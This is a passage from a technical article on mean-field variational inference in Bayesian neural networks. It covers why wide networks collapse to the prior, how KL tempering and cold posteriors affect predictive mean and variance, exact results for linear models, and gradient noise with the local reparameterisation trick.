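2. Bound the KL term of the best $q$. Its ELBO is at least as high as the prior's, and the log-likelihood has an upper limit, so the KL term cannot exceed some constant. This constant does not depend on $M$ either.
3. Show that a mean prediction away from zero needs a KL term that grows with $M$.

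The third step is easiest to follow at $x = 0$, where only the biases matter. A mean-field $q$ treats $u_j$ and $b_j$ as independent, so

$$\mathbb{E}[f(0)] = \frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sum_{j}\mathbb{E}[u_j]\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi(b_j)].$$

Let $\varphi$ be an odd function, meaning that $\varphi(-z) = -\varphi(z)$, with a slope of at most 1. The function tanh is an example. The noise in $b_j$ is symmetric, so its effects on an odd function cancel, and a bias with mean zero gives an average activation of zero. In general, the average activation is no larger than the mean of the bias, ignoring signs. Since the product of two numbers is never more than half the sum of their squares,

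$$|\mathbb{E}[f(0)]| \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sum_j \frac{\mathbb{E}[u_j]^2 + \mathbb{E}[b_j]^2}{2} \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)}{\sqrt M}.$$

The last inequality holds because the KL term contains half the squared mean of every weight. A mean prediction of 1 therefore requires a KL term of at least $\sqrt M$ nats, which is 10 nats with 100 units and 1,000 nats with a million. The possible gain in log-likelihood is the same at both widths, so beyond some width the KL term required to fit the data exceeds that gain. Other inputs change the constant, but the bound still grows as $\sqrt M$.

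The 2021 proof covers only one activation, the error function, which is shaped like tanh. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) extends it to fully connected networks of any depth and to all odd activations with bounded slope. The extension also covers sigmoid activations, which are odd apart from a constant, if one allows for a constant shift in the output.

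For a Gaussian likelihood, the 2022 theorem shows that the whole predictive distribution converges to the prior's. The expected log-likelihood in this case depends only on the mean and variance of the predictions at the training inputs. Both tend to the prior's values, so the difference in expected log-likelihood between the best $q$ and the prior tends to zero. The KL term of the best $q$ cannot exceed this difference, so it also tends to zero, even though it is a sum over ever more weights. For some other likelihoods, including the logistic one, Coker and colleagues proved that the mean and variance converge to the prior's and conjectured that the full distribution does too.

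### The exact posterior does not ignore the data

As a network gets wider, its output under the prior becomes a sum of many small random contributions. By the central limit theorem, its outputs at any set of inputs become jointly Gaussian. The prior over functions therefore converges to a Gaussian process, called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP). Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) proved in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* that the exact posterior also converges to the NNGP posterior for the same data. They checked this on a small data set with exact samples from a finite network.

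The NNGP posterior has a mean that follows the training points and a spread that widens away from them. The prior and likelihood alone therefore do not cause the collapse in Coker and colleagues' theorem, which also requires the mean-field approximation. Exact inference would prevent the collapse, but a better optimiser would not.

A mean-field $q$ draws the output weights independently of the hidden weights. In the exact posterior, each draw of the hidden weights comes with output weights that suit it, so $\mathbb{E}[u_j\varphi]$ can differ from zero even when $\mathbb{E}[u_j]$ and $\mathbb{E}[\varphi]$ are both close to zero.

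Coker and colleagues point out that a model whose hidden weights are drawn once and then held fixed does not have this problem. Its activations are known numbers, so each output weight can shift by about $1/\sqrt M$ in the direction that improves the fit. Together, the $M$ shifts change both the output and the KL term by an amount of order one, whereas the KL term would otherwise rise by order $\sqrt M$. This fixes the mean prediction, but making the predictions precise with independent output weights would still require narrowing the distributions of many of those weights.

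Random weights are only part of the explanation, however. The inequality for $f(0)$ uses only the squared means, which weight decay also penalises, so the same argument shows that a MAP estimate under this prior also tends to the zero function. Deterministic networks usually avoid this because practitioners do not increase weight decay with width in this way. This is consistent with Aitchison's remark that the best weight decay is lower than the MAP interpretation suggests.

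### Experiments from 125 units to four million

The theorem concerns a limit, so experiments are needed to show whether the collapse begins at realistic widths. In 2021, Coker and colleagues trained networks with 125 to 32,000 hidden units on three small data sets: two points, 20 noisy points from a sine wave, and 27 winning paces from Olympic marathons. As the width increased, the mean prediction moved towards zero on all three, while the NNGP fitted all three data sets well. The variance of the predictions also moved towards the prior's but was still far from it at the largest width.

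The 2022 experiments added larger regression datasets, including one with 1,030 measurements of concrete strength. With tanh activations, the mean prediction's test error grew with width on every dataset that had test data. On the two-point dataset, whose targets are −1 and 1, the mean prediction was within about 0.01 of zero once the network had more than 1,000 units.

These widths are ordinary, but the data sets are tiny. Coker and colleagues state that their bounds are too loose to be useful for networks of the usual size. The KL term of the best $q$ can grow in proportion to the number of examples $n$, and for $L$ hidden layers the proof requires $M$ to grow faster than $n^{L+1}$. With one hidden layer and 50,000 examples, $n^2$ is 2.5 billion units. The experiments show that collapse can begin at much smaller widths than the bounds require, but the theorem can't be used to predict the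 width at which it begins on a large data set.

The effect of depth is also unsettled. The bounds weaken with each added layer, which suggests that deeper networks must be wider before they collapse. But in purely linear networks, the largest possible mean prediction for a given KL term shrinks as $M^{-L/2}$, so it falls faster with width in deeper networks.

Large data sets can remove the problem, because the ratio of data to weights matters more than the number of weights alone. Shen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 773 million weights on about 49 billion tokens. If only a tenth of those tokens were distinct and fitting gained just one nat for each, the budget would still be about six nats per weight, more than enough to narrow every weight to a hundredth of the prior's width. Prior dominance is therefore not a concern for a model with this much data per weight, if each token counts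 as one example in the ELBO.

### ReLU networks are a partial exception

Most modern image networks use the ReLU activation, which returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and so is not an odd function. The 2021 paper found that wide ReLU networks also ignored the two-point data set and suggested that the theorem probably extends to them. The 2022 paper proved that the theorem does not hold for ReLU in general.

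The reason is that a ReLU unit has a positive average output even under the prior. If the mean of every output weight shifts by $1/\sqrt M$, the squared shifts add up to 1 and the KL term rises by only half a nat. The mean prediction changes by $\mathbb{E}[\varphi]$, which does not shrink with width and varies with $x$. A wide ReLU network can therefore move its mean prediction towards one particular function with only a small KL penalty in the ELBO.

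To show that this can matter, Coker and colleagues constructed a data set of two points that lie almost exactly on such a function, with targets of 8.24 at $x=0$ and 11.66 at $x=1$. They then trained networks with 4,096,000 hidden units. The ReLU network fitted the points, while a network with the error function returned to the prior. On the original two-point set, with targets of −1 and 1 at $x=-1$ and $x=1$, the ReLU network also stayed close to the prior. Such a function cannot fit both of those targets, because the prior's symmetry gives it the same value at both inputs.

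On the other data sets, only some wide ReLU networks moved towards the prior, but the fit tended to get worse with width. So a ReLU network can underfit without returning fully to the prior, and no general theorem yet describes its best mean-field posterior.

### How the KL term would have to scale

Huix, Durmus and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved a collapse that includes ReLU activations and the cross-entropy loss, for one hidden layer. Their result appears to contradict the ReLU counterexample, but they scale the network differently. They divide the output by the number of units instead of its square root:

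$$f(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} u_j\,\varphi(v_j\cdot x).$$

This form comes from the theory of gradient descent in wide networks, in which a network's output is an average over its units. With standard normal weights, it is equivalent to a prior variance of $1/M^2$ for the output weights, whereas Coker and colleagues use $1/M$. The units' random contributions average out, so the prior's predictions shrink to zero as the network widens. The shift that helped ReLU networks while staying close to the prior also stops working, because it changes the output by only about $1/\sqrt M$.

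Because of the different scaling, Huix and colleagues' theorem is weaker evidence against the mean-field approximation than the theorem of Coker and colleagues. Once nearly all of the prior's probability lies on functions close to zero, a fixed data set cannot outweigh the prior even with exact inference, so the exact posterior's predictions also return to zero. The collapse in Huix and colleagues' theorem therefore results as much from a very strong prior as from the mean-field approximation.

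A classifier whose outputs are all zero assigns equal probability to every class. Huix and colleagues show that the prior's loss on $n$ examples tends to $n$ times the logarithm of the number of classes. Under their scaling, a network can predict at chance with a KL term of zero, as the budget calculation assumed.

Their scaling also leads to a simple rule for the KL term. To change an average over $M$ units by a fixed amount, the typical unit must itself change by a fixed amount, so the KL term grows in proportion to $M$. The log-likelihood grows in proportion to $n$. The two stay in balance if one multiplies the KL term by

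$$T = \tau\,\frac{n}{M},$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that the user chooses. For a fixed data set, doubling the width should therefore halve the temperature of the tempered posterior. The ordinary ELBO has $T = 1$, which means $\tau = M/n$, so the KL term dominates when hidden units greatly outnumber examples. The rule does not give a best temperature for any particular network, because it leaves $\tau$ open.

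Huix and colleagues used Bayes by Backprop to train a one-hidden-layer network on MNIST and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at different values of $\tau$. A large $\tau$ lowered test accuracy and raised the negative log-likelihood, while a small one gave good results on both. At intermediate values, confidence fell faster than accuracy, so the networks were underconfident and the calibration error rose. At the largest values, the calibration error was low again, but only because accuracy and confidence were both low. These experiments show that a strong KL term harms the fit, but they do not test the predicted dependence on width, since each network had a fixed size.

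One drawback of balancing the terms this way is that the posterior does not narrow as data are added. In ordinary Bayesian inference it narrows because the likelihood grows while the prior stays the same, but here the KL term is multiplied by $n$ and grows just as fast. In a very wide network, the noise in the weights also averages out over the units and hardly affects the predictions. Training then amounts to minimising an ordinary loss with a penalty, and Huix and colleagues warn against taking the resulting uncertainty estimates at face value.

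### Whether training reaches the optimum

These collapse theorems all describe the best $q$, which training may never reach. Coker and colleagues tried starting from very small variances, and from means already fitted to the data, but neither changed their overall results much. They trained for 20,000 passes over at most a few dozen points, which gave the variances ample time to widen. But in the slower-moving IVON runs, the starting variance made a large difference.

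Descours, Huix and colleagues (2023), in *Law of Large Numbers for Bayesian two-layer Neural Network*, studied the path of training instead of its end point. They used the same $1/M$ output scaling for regression with one hidden layer, and multiplied the KL term by $1/M$ in the objective for each example, or $n/M$ when summed over the data set. They proved that, as the network grows, the distribution of the units' means and variances follows a single deterministic equation throughout training. The loss and the KL term both still affect this equation, so the rescaling does prevent either from dominating.

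The proof gives the same limit for Bayes by Backprop and for an idealised version that computes the average over the weight noise exactly. In a very wide network of this kind, the noise from sampling weights therefore cancels across units and does not change the average course of training. A method that Descours and colleagues call Minimal VI also has this limit, and it takes less computation because it draws only two random vectors per step and shares them among all units. In a toy problem with five inputs, all three methods were already close to the limit with 300 units.

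The theorem assumes smooth, bounded activations and a training time fixed in advance, with the number of steps proportional to the width. It does not establish that continued training approaches the best $q$. In a follow-up, *Central Limit Theorem for Bayesian Neural Network trained with Variational Inference*, Descours, Huix and colleagues (2024) studied the random fluctuations around the limit and found them larger for Minimal VI than for Bayes by Backprop. They still describe convergence to a global optimum as an open question.

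## Exact results for linear models

For a few simple models, we can write down the best mean-field posterior without relying on training to find it. Linear regression is one, because its predictions are a weighted sum of the inputs. Another is a linear network with two layers of weights and no activation function. If the data come from the assumed prior and likelihood, exact Bayesian inference is the best possible method on average, so any shortfall must come from the mean-field approximation.

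### The best mean-field posterior in linear regression

Let each input $x_i$ have $P$ entries, and let the target be $y_i = w\cdot x_i$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_y^2$. Each of the $P$ weights has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $s^2$. The exact posterior is then a Gaussian with some mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$, where

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{\sigma_y^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top + \frac{1}{s^2}I .$$

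For a mean-field $q$ with means $\mu$ and variances $\sigma_j^2$, the KL divergence between $q$ and this posterior is, up to a constant,

$$\frac12(\mu-m)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-m) + \frac12\sum_{j=1}^{P}\left[\sigma_j^2\,(\Sigma^{-1})_{jj} - \log\sigma_j^2\right].$$

The first part is zero when $\mu = m$, so the best mean-field posterior has the same mean as the exact posterior. Minimising the second part gives $\sigma_j^2 = 1/(\Sigma^{-1})_{jj}$.

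Odgers and colleagues rewrite this variance as a weighted harmonic mean. Let $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_P$ be the variances of the exact posterior along its principal axes, the perpendicular directions in which it has no correlations. Then

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_j^2} = \sum_{k=1}^{P}\frac{\omega_{jk}}{\delta_k},$$

where $\omega_{jk}$ is the squared cosine of the angle between the axis of weight $j$ and principal axis $k$. These shares add up to 1 for each weight. The true variance of weight $j$ is the ordinary weighted average, $\sum_k\omega_{jk}\delta_k$, which is never smaller than the harmonic mean. Mean-field therefore understates the variance of individual weights, as textbooks usually say. Predictions depend on combinations of weights, however, and for these the error can go the other way.

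### A worked example

Suppose every input lies along the unit vector $(1,\dots,1)/\sqrt P$. Let the prior precision (the inverse of variance) be 1, and suppose the data add a precision of 99 along this vector. The exact posterior variance is then $1/(1+99) = 0.01$ along this vector and 1 in every perpendicular direction.

Each weight's axis has a share of only $1/P$ in the data direction, so each weight has a mean-field variance of

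$$\sigma_j^2 = \frac{1}{1+99/P}.$$

All the weights have the same variance, so $q$ is a sphere and has this variance in every direction:

| | 2 weights | 1,024 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Exact variance along the data | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Exact variance in a perpendicular direction | 1 | 1 |
| Mean-field variance in any direction | 0.0198 | 0.91 |
| Temperature that corrects the variance along the data | 0.505 | 0.011 |

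With two weights, the mean-field approximation is too wide along the data by a factor of two and far too narrow in the perpendicular direction. With 1,024 weights, it is 91 times too wide along the data, and the data have almost no effect on how certain its predictions are. To be narrow along the data, an independent $q$ would have to narrow the distributions of all 1,024 weights, and the KL term penalizes this too heavily.

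Odgers and colleagues prove that the ratio of mean-field variance to exact variance, averaged over the principal axes, is always exactly 1, so overestimates along some axes balance underestimates along others. In the second column of the table, one ratio of 91 offsets 1,023 ratios of 0.91.

### Why the excess falls on the training inputs

The main result of Odgers and colleagues, their Theorem 3.7, is that mean-field overstates the predictive variance at the training inputs on average, or matches it in special cases. Writing $S$ for the diagonal matrix of the variances $\sigma_j^2$, the theorem states

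$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i^\top S x_i \;\ge\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i^\top\Sigma x_i .$$

The proof is short. For any covariance matrix $C$, the formula for $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_y^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i^\top C x_i = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}C) - \frac{\mathrm{tr}(C)}{s^2},$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term on the right is $P$ for $C=\Sigma$, and it is also $P$ for $C=S$, because each $\sigma_j^2$ is the inverse of a diagonal entry of $\Sigma^{-1}$. The two sides of the theorem therefore differ only through the total variance of the weights. Since mean-field understates that total, it must overstate the variance at the training inputs.

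Half of the left-hand side of the same equation is the expected training log-likelihood lost to noise in the weights. In the worked example, this loss is about 0.5 nats for the exact posterior, which matches the usual loss of half a nat per well-determined direction. For the mean-field approximation, it is 1 nat with two weights and 45 nats with 1,024. The mean prediction is the same in all of these cases, so the underfitting is due entirely to underconfidence.

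The theorem concerns an average, so mean-field can still understate the variance at some training inputs. The theorem also assumes that all weights have the same prior variance. When the principal axes coincide with the axes of the weights, the exact posterior has no correlations, so mean-field makes no error.

### The effect of temperature

Odgers and colleagues show that cooling multiplies the covariance of the best mean-field posterior by $T$ and leaves its mean unchanged, as it does for the exact posterior. A suitable cold temperature can therefore correct the variance along the data. In the worked example, that temperature also shrinks the variance in perpendicular directions to 0.01, when it should be 1, so no single temperature gives the right variance in both cases.

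Odgers and colleagues simulated data of this kind 10,000 times with 2 and with 1,024 weights. On test inputs like the training inputs, cooling improved the negative log-likelihood until the mean-field approximation matched the exact posterior, and further cooling made it worse. With 1,024 weights, mean-field at $T=1$ did far worse than the MAP estimate, although the exact posterior did better than both. So a Bayesian method can do worse than deterministic training even when nothing is wrong with the prior, the likelihood or the optimisation.

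On test inputs perpendicular to the training data, the two-weight model did best at a temperature above 1. With 1,024 weights, the best temperature was about 1, because the mean-field variance was already close to the prior's.

Two further experiments replaced the raw inputs with fixed nonlinear functions of those inputs, which let the model fit curves while remaining linear in its weights. One used bell-shaped functions to fit a sinc curve, a wave that dies away on both sides. The exact predictions were nearly the same with 16 functions as with 1,024. The mean-field predictions matched them well with 16 functions, but their intervals were much too wide with 1,024.

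The other experiment used 500 bell-shaped functions on several standard regression datasets. Odgers and colleagues held out some test data at random and formed an out-of-distribution test set by sorting the examples by one input and splitting off part of the range. They searched 100 temperatures for the one at which mean-field predictions came closest to the exact ones. On the training data and the ordinary test data, the best temperature was below 1 for every dataset and every measure of distance. It was always higher for out-of-distribution data than for ordinary test data, and often above 1. Because the model may be wrong about the real targets, the temperatures that best match exact inference may not give the best predictions of those targets.

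This explanation of the cold posterior effect doesn't assume a fault in the prior or likelihood, but it applies only to mean-field inference. Wenzel and colleagues found the effect by sampling, without a mean-field $q$.

### How the inputs must scale

Odgers and colleagues also state a limit, their Proposition 5.1: for data along a single direction, the mean-field variance returns to the prior's as the number of weights grows. As stated, this needs a correction. Their inputs have the form $\varepsilon(1,\dots,1)$, where the spread of $\varepsilon$ does not depend on $P$, so the squared length of an input grows in proportion to $P$. Every weight then has a mean-field variance of

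$$\frac{1}{1/s^2 + \sum_i\varepsilon_i^2/\sigma_y^2},$$

which does not depend on $P$ and so does not return to $s^2$.

The proof keeps the exact posterior's smallest variance fixed as $P$ grows. This requires inputs of fixed length, such as $\varepsilon(1,\dots,1)/\sqrt P$, and the proposition holds once the inputs are scaled this way. The worked example uses this scaling, as do the wide networks of the previous section, where a factor of $1/\sqrt M$ keeps the length of the hidden layer's output roughly constant.

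The overestimate doesn't depend on the correction. With the original inputs, the exact variance along the data shrinks as $1/P$ while the mean-field variance stays the same, so the ratio of mean-field to exact variance still grows without limit.

### Two layers of weights

In linear regression, mean-field at least gets the mean right. It can lose the mean as well once two layers of weights multiply each other. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, solved this case for a network with $d$ inputs and $M$ hidden units,

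$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{M}u_j\,(v_j\cdot x).$$

The prior variance is $1/M$ for each output weight $u_j$ and $1/d$ for each entry of $v_j$. These variances keep the prior's predictions at the same scale for every width, as in the theorem of Coker and colleagues on nonlinear networks. The analysis assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have a mean square of 1. A linear transformation can bring most datasets into this form, but it also changes the prior on the original weights.

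The best mean-field posterior has at most one active unit, meaning one whose weights have nonzero means. If several units are active, moving their combined contribution to the mean prediction into a single unit does not lower the ELBO. The weight distributions of the emptied units then no longer have to be so narrow, and widening them raises the ELBO, so a posterior with several active units cannot be the best. This is an exact form of the overpruning that Trippe and Turner described in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2018).

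Even the last unit is active only if the data are strong enough. Let $\hat w$ be the least-squares coefficients, let $\bar w$ be the coefficients of the network's mean prediction, and let $G = n/\sigma_y^2$. Two bounds decide the matter:

1. Moving the means away from zero adds at least $T\sqrt{dM}\,\lVert\bar w\rVert$ to the KL term, after its multiplication by the temperature $T$.
2. The move raises the expected log-likelihood by at most $G\lVert\hat w\rVert\,\lVert\bar w\rVert$.

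The mean prediction is therefore zero at every input whenever

$$T \ge \frac{\tau_*}{\sqrt M},\qquad \tau_* = \frac{G\lVert\hat w\rVert}{\sqrt d}.$$

For the ordinary posterior, $T=1$, this means a width of at least $\tau_*^2$, which grows as the square of the number of examples. So, at least for linear networks, the previous section's requirement that $M$ grow faster than $n^2$ is not just a weakness of the general proof.

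The variance follows a different rule. Each unit contributes about $1/M$ of the predictive variance, and the data narrow its weights only if $G/(MT)$ is not small. At $T=1$, the variance therefore starts to return to the prior's once the width is comparable to $G$, which can happen long before the mean reaches zero. Take a network with 10 inputs, 1,000 examples, a noise variance of 1 and least-squares coefficients of length 1. Solving the equations of Zhang and Randrianarisoa at $T=1$ gives these values:

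| Hidden units | Mean, relative to least squares | Variance, relative to the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 0.9 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Exact posterior, infinite width | 0.99 | 0.01 |

At 1,000 units the mean is still within about a tenth of the right value, but the variance is 50 times too large.

Deterministic training with the same prior would give $1-\sqrt M/\tau_*$ times the least-squares prediction, and the mean-field predictive mean approaches the same value as $M$ and $\tau_*^2$ grow together. The penalty on the weight means therefore explains why the predictive mean shrinks, as in the previous section, while the excess variance comes only from the random weights.

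### Different temperatures for the mean and the variance

Since the KL term causes both errors, an obvious remedy is to multiply it by a temperature $T$ that falls as the width $M$ grows. Zhang and Randrianarisoa worked out the limit for every schedule of the form $T=\tau/M^c$, with positive constants $\tau$ and $c$. They compared the results with the NNGP posterior, which is the limit of exact inference at $T=1$.

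They also computed the best mean-field posterior for 40 simulated examples with two inputs and a noise variance of 20, at widths from 16 to 268 million. For the test input they chose, the exact posterior has a mean of 1.026 and a variance of 0.25, the least-squares prediction is 2.051, and the prior variance is 0.5. The last two columns give the limits for this input:

| Schedule | Limiting mean | Limiting variance | Mean in the example | Variance in the example |
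|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c<1/2$ | Zero | Prior | 0 | 0.5 |
| $c=1/2$, $\tau\ge\tau_*$ | Zero | Prior | 0 | 0.5 |
| $c=1/2$, $\tau<\tau_*$ | $1-\tau/\tau_*$ times least squares | Prior | 1.026 if $\tau=1.454$ | 0.5 |
| $1/2<c<1$ | Least squares | Prior | 2.051 | 0.5 |
| $c=1$ | Least squares | Between zero and the prior's, depending on $\tau$ | 2.051 | 0.25 if $\tau=2.618$ |
| $c>1$ | Least squares | Zero | 2.051 | 0 |

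The mean first becomes nonzero at $c=1/2$, but the variance does not change until $c=1$. At that point the mean has already passed its exact value and reached the least-squares prediction, which ignores the prior. No schedule of this form recovers both the exact mean and the exact variance. With 1,024 hidden units, the formula that corrects the mean gives $T=0.045$, and the formula that corrects the variance gives $T=0.0026$.

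At the largest width, the computed values were within 0.01 of these limits, except for the variances at $c=0.95$ and $c=1.05$. For $c=0.95$, the variance fell to 0.29 at about 1,000 units and had risen only to 0.356 at 268 million units. At practical widths, a schedule with $c$ slightly on the wrong side of 1 can therefore do almost as well as one on the right side.

How much the conflict matters depends on the data. The exact mean is $G/(G+d)$ times the least-squares prediction. In the simulation, $G$ and $d$ are both 2, so exact inference halves the least-squares prediction, and a schedule with $c=1$ gets the mean wrong by a factor of two. With 100 times as many examples, the factor would be 0.99, and tempering to correct the variance would cause an error of only about 1% in the mean.

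Cooling is no substitute for tempering in this model. Zhang and Randrianarisoa leave cold posteriors to later work, but their bounds imply that, with the prior variance held fixed, a cold posterior's mean prediction is still zero at any temperature when the width is at least $\tau_*^2$, because cooling keeps the full penalty on the means. In linear regression, cooling is the better choice because the mean is already right and tempering would move it.

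### Weighting the data by the number of parameters

In *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, Harvey, Petrov and Hughes proposed multiplying the expected log-likelihood by $D/n$, where $D$ is the number of weights. This is the same as setting the temperature to $T = n/D$. Their $q$ is simpler than mean-field because all the weights share one variance.

They justify the rule with regression on $D$ fixed random features of the input. For a prior variance of 1, the best shared variance under the ordinary ELBO is

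$$\sigma^2 = \frac{D}{D + \sum_i\lVert\phi(x_i)\rVert^2/\sigma_y^2},$$

where $\phi(x_i)$ is the vector of features, whose length stays about the same as $D$ grows. This is the formula of the worked example again, with the sum in place of 99, and it tends to the prior variance of 1. Under the new rule, the variance instead tends to $1/(1+\sigma_k^2/\sigma_y^2)$, where $\sigma_k^2$ is the typical squared length of $\phi(x_i)$. It therefore stays below the prior's however many features there are.

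Harvey and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The solution that maximised the ordinary ELBO had a test accuracy of 28.6%, compared with 87.3% for the reweighted objective. During ordinary training, the KL term fell towards zero while the expected log-likelihood did not visibly improve. The less accurate solution also had the higher ELBO across a range of prior variances, so its low accuracy was due to the objective rather than a failure of optimisation. The single shared variance makes this a harsher test than mean-field, since $q$ cannot have a small variance for the important weights and a large variance for the others.

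With a prior centred on the pretrained weights, the reweighted ResNet-50 was nearly as accurate as deterministic training with a tuned weight decay. Across eight combinations of dataset and training-set size, it was 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points less accurate in six, equally accurate in one and more accurate in one. Because it learns the prior variances during training, it needed only four training runs per combination, while the deterministic search needed 144.

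A linear network with $M$ hidden units and $d$ inputs has $M(d+1)$ weights, so the rule sets $T = \tau/M$ with $\tau = n/(d+1)$. According to Zhang and Randrianarisoa, the mean under this schedule, which has $c=1$, tends to the least-squares prediction, and the variance is larger than the exact variance whenever $n\ge(d+1)^2$. In their simulated example, the rule would give $\tau = 13.3$, a limiting mean of 2.051 instead of 1.026, and a limiting variance of 0.41 instead of 0.25.

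As with the rule of Huix and colleagues, collecting more data would not narrow these intervals, because the data always have the weight of $D$ examples. With the noise variance held fixed, the limiting variance is the same for 40 examples as for 40,000. Harvey and colleagues support their choice mainly with experiments on classification accuracy, which can be good even if the variance is wrong. They also report that their method understates the variance far from the data, and they call for more theory.

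### What carries over to nonlinear networks

The regression results apply exactly to a nonlinear network if its output layer is the only random layer, that layer's input features are fixed and the likelihood is Gaussian. Mean-field inference in a wide output layer can therefore make predictions underconfident even without noise in the earlier layers.

The results for linear models are only approximate for a fully Bayesian network. Near a peak of the posterior, we can treat the network's output as linear in the weights, with its gradient with respect to the weights replacing the input $x$. Odgers and colleagues note that the loss of a deep network is typically steep in a few directions and nearly flat in the rest. Mean-field overstates the variance most in this situation. But the linear approximation holds only near the peak, and the wide distributions that the theory predicts may extend well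 beyond that region.

Coker and colleagues proved that the mean is also lost at $T=1$ in wide networks with odd activations. Nobody has proved that the mean and variance of nonlinear or deeper networks need different temperatures.

There is little evidence from trained networks. In the sine-curve experiment with IVON, the larger network had much wider intervals but still a reasonable mean, which matches the behaviour of linear networks at moderate widths. But Odgers and colleagues did not compare either network with its exact posterior, so it is unclear how much of the extra width is error. The 2021 experiments of Coker and colleagues match linear networks less well, because at the largest width the mean had moved towards zero while the variance was still far from the prior's.

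## Measuring the noise that random weights add

In the linear models above, random weights harmed the fit even at the exact maximum of the ELBO. When a network is trained by sampling its weights, the random draws also make the gradients noisy. Both effects come from the weight variance, but drawing more samples reduces only the gradient noise.

A single weight shows the difference. Suppose the total training loss is quadratic around the mean $\mu$, with slope $g$ and curvature $h$. A draw $w = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$ then gives

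$$\text{loss} = \ell(\mu) + g\sigma\varepsilon + \tfrac12 h\sigma^2\varepsilon^2, \qquad \text{gradient} = g + h\sigma\varepsilon .$$

The expected gradient is $g$, the correct value, but the expected loss is $\ell(\mu) + \frac12 h\sigma^2$. With $h = 100$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the gradient from one draw has a standard deviation of 10, and averaging 100 draws reduces it to 1. Averaging more draws doesn't reduce the expected loss, which stays 0.5 nats above the loss at the mean.

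For a whole network with independent noise in each weight, the same expansion gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell(w)] \approx \ell(\mu) + \frac12\sum_j \sigma_j^2 h_j .$$

Many tiny contributions can add up to a large total. In the earlier example with 1,024 weights, each weight adds only 0.044 nats, but together they add 45 nats.

If the loss is exactly quadratic, the extra term doesn't depend on the means, so it doesn't move them. In a real network, the curvature of the loss changes with the weights, so training can lower the extra term by moving the means to a flatter region. Shen and colleagues explain the better accuracy of IVON's mean weights this way. But if the flat regions contain only poor fits, moving the means there causes underfitting.

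### Why larger batches do not average the noise away

Deterministic training also has noisy gradients, because each batch contains only some of the data. Larger batches reduce that noise, but they reduce the noise from random weights much less when every example in the batch uses the same draw of the weights, as in Bayes by Backprop.

Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, derived the reason. Let $L_i$ be the log-likelihood of example $i$ under the sampled weights, and let the batch have $B$ examples. The variance of the batch average contains $B$ variances and $B(B-1)$ covariances:

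$$\mathrm{Var}\left[\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}L_i\right] = \frac{1}{B^2}\left[B\,V + B(B-1)\,C\right] = \frac{V}{B} + \frac{B-1}{B}\,C .$$

Here $V$ is the variance of one example's log-likelihood and $C$ is the covariance between two examples. As the batch grows, the term with $V$ shrinks and the term with $C$ approaches $C$. With $B = 128$, $V = 1$ and $C = 0.5$, the variance is 0.504, and increasing the batch to 1,024 examples lowers it only to 0.5005. If each example had its own independent weight noise, $C$ would be zero and the variance at $B = 128$ would be 0.0078.

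The covariance arises because one bad weight draw makes the network worse on many examples at once. For independently chosen examples, $C$ equals the variance across weight draws of the log-likelihood averaged over the whole data set, so it cannot be negative. Running each batch with $K$ separate weight draws divides $C$ by $K$ but takes $K$ times as much computation. The same algebra applies to each entry of the gradient.

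### Separate noise for each example

Giving each example its own weight matrix would remove the covariance, but a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs would then need a million random numbers per example. Kingma and colleagues avoid this with the local reparameterisation trick. It relies on the fact that the weights affect the loss only through the sums that enter each unit. For an example with inputs $a_i$ to the layer, it works as follows:

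1. Compute the mean of each unit's sum, $m_j = \sum_i a_i\mu_{ij}$.
2. Compute its variance, $v_j = \sum_i a_i^2\sigma_{ij}^2$.
3. Draw one standard normal number $\zeta_j$ per unit and example, and set the sum to $m_j + \sqrt{v_j}\,\zeta_j$.

With independent Gaussian weights, these sums have exactly the distribution that separate weight matrices would produce. The layer needs a thousand random numbers per example instead of a million. In Kingma and colleagues' experiments, a pass through the data took 7.4 seconds, compared with 1,635 seconds when they drew separate weights for each example.

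Local reparameterisation also gives less noisy gradients for each $\sigma$ than separate weight matrices do. With separate matrices, a sum over 1,000 inputs depends on 1,000 random weights, so the effect of any one weight's noise is hard to detect, whereas local reparameterisation uses only one random number per sum.

Kingma and colleagues measured these differences on a network with three hidden layers, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They used a version of mean-field in which the noise is proportional to each weight's mean. The table gives the average variance of the gradient for batches of 1,000 images, after 10 and 100 passes through the data:

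| Source of noise | Top layer, 10 passes | Top layer, 100 passes | Bottom layer, 10 passes | Bottom layer, 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight draw per batch | 49,000 | 4,300 | 850 | 330 |
| One weight draw per example | 14,000 | 2,600 | 430 | 250 |
| Local reparameterisation | 7,800 | 1,200 | 190 | 110 |
| No weight noise | 2,800 | 59 | 130 | 9 |

Local reparameterisation reduced gradient variance by a factor of three to six compared with drawing one set of weights per batch. After 100 passes, its gradients still had 12 to 20 times the variance of gradients without weight noise. By then the network fitted most of the images, so its gradients without noise were small, but random weights kept disturbing predictions that were already correct.

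The trick is exact only for fully connected layers. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in an image, so the noise at those positions is correlated, and drawing each sum separately would lose this correlation.

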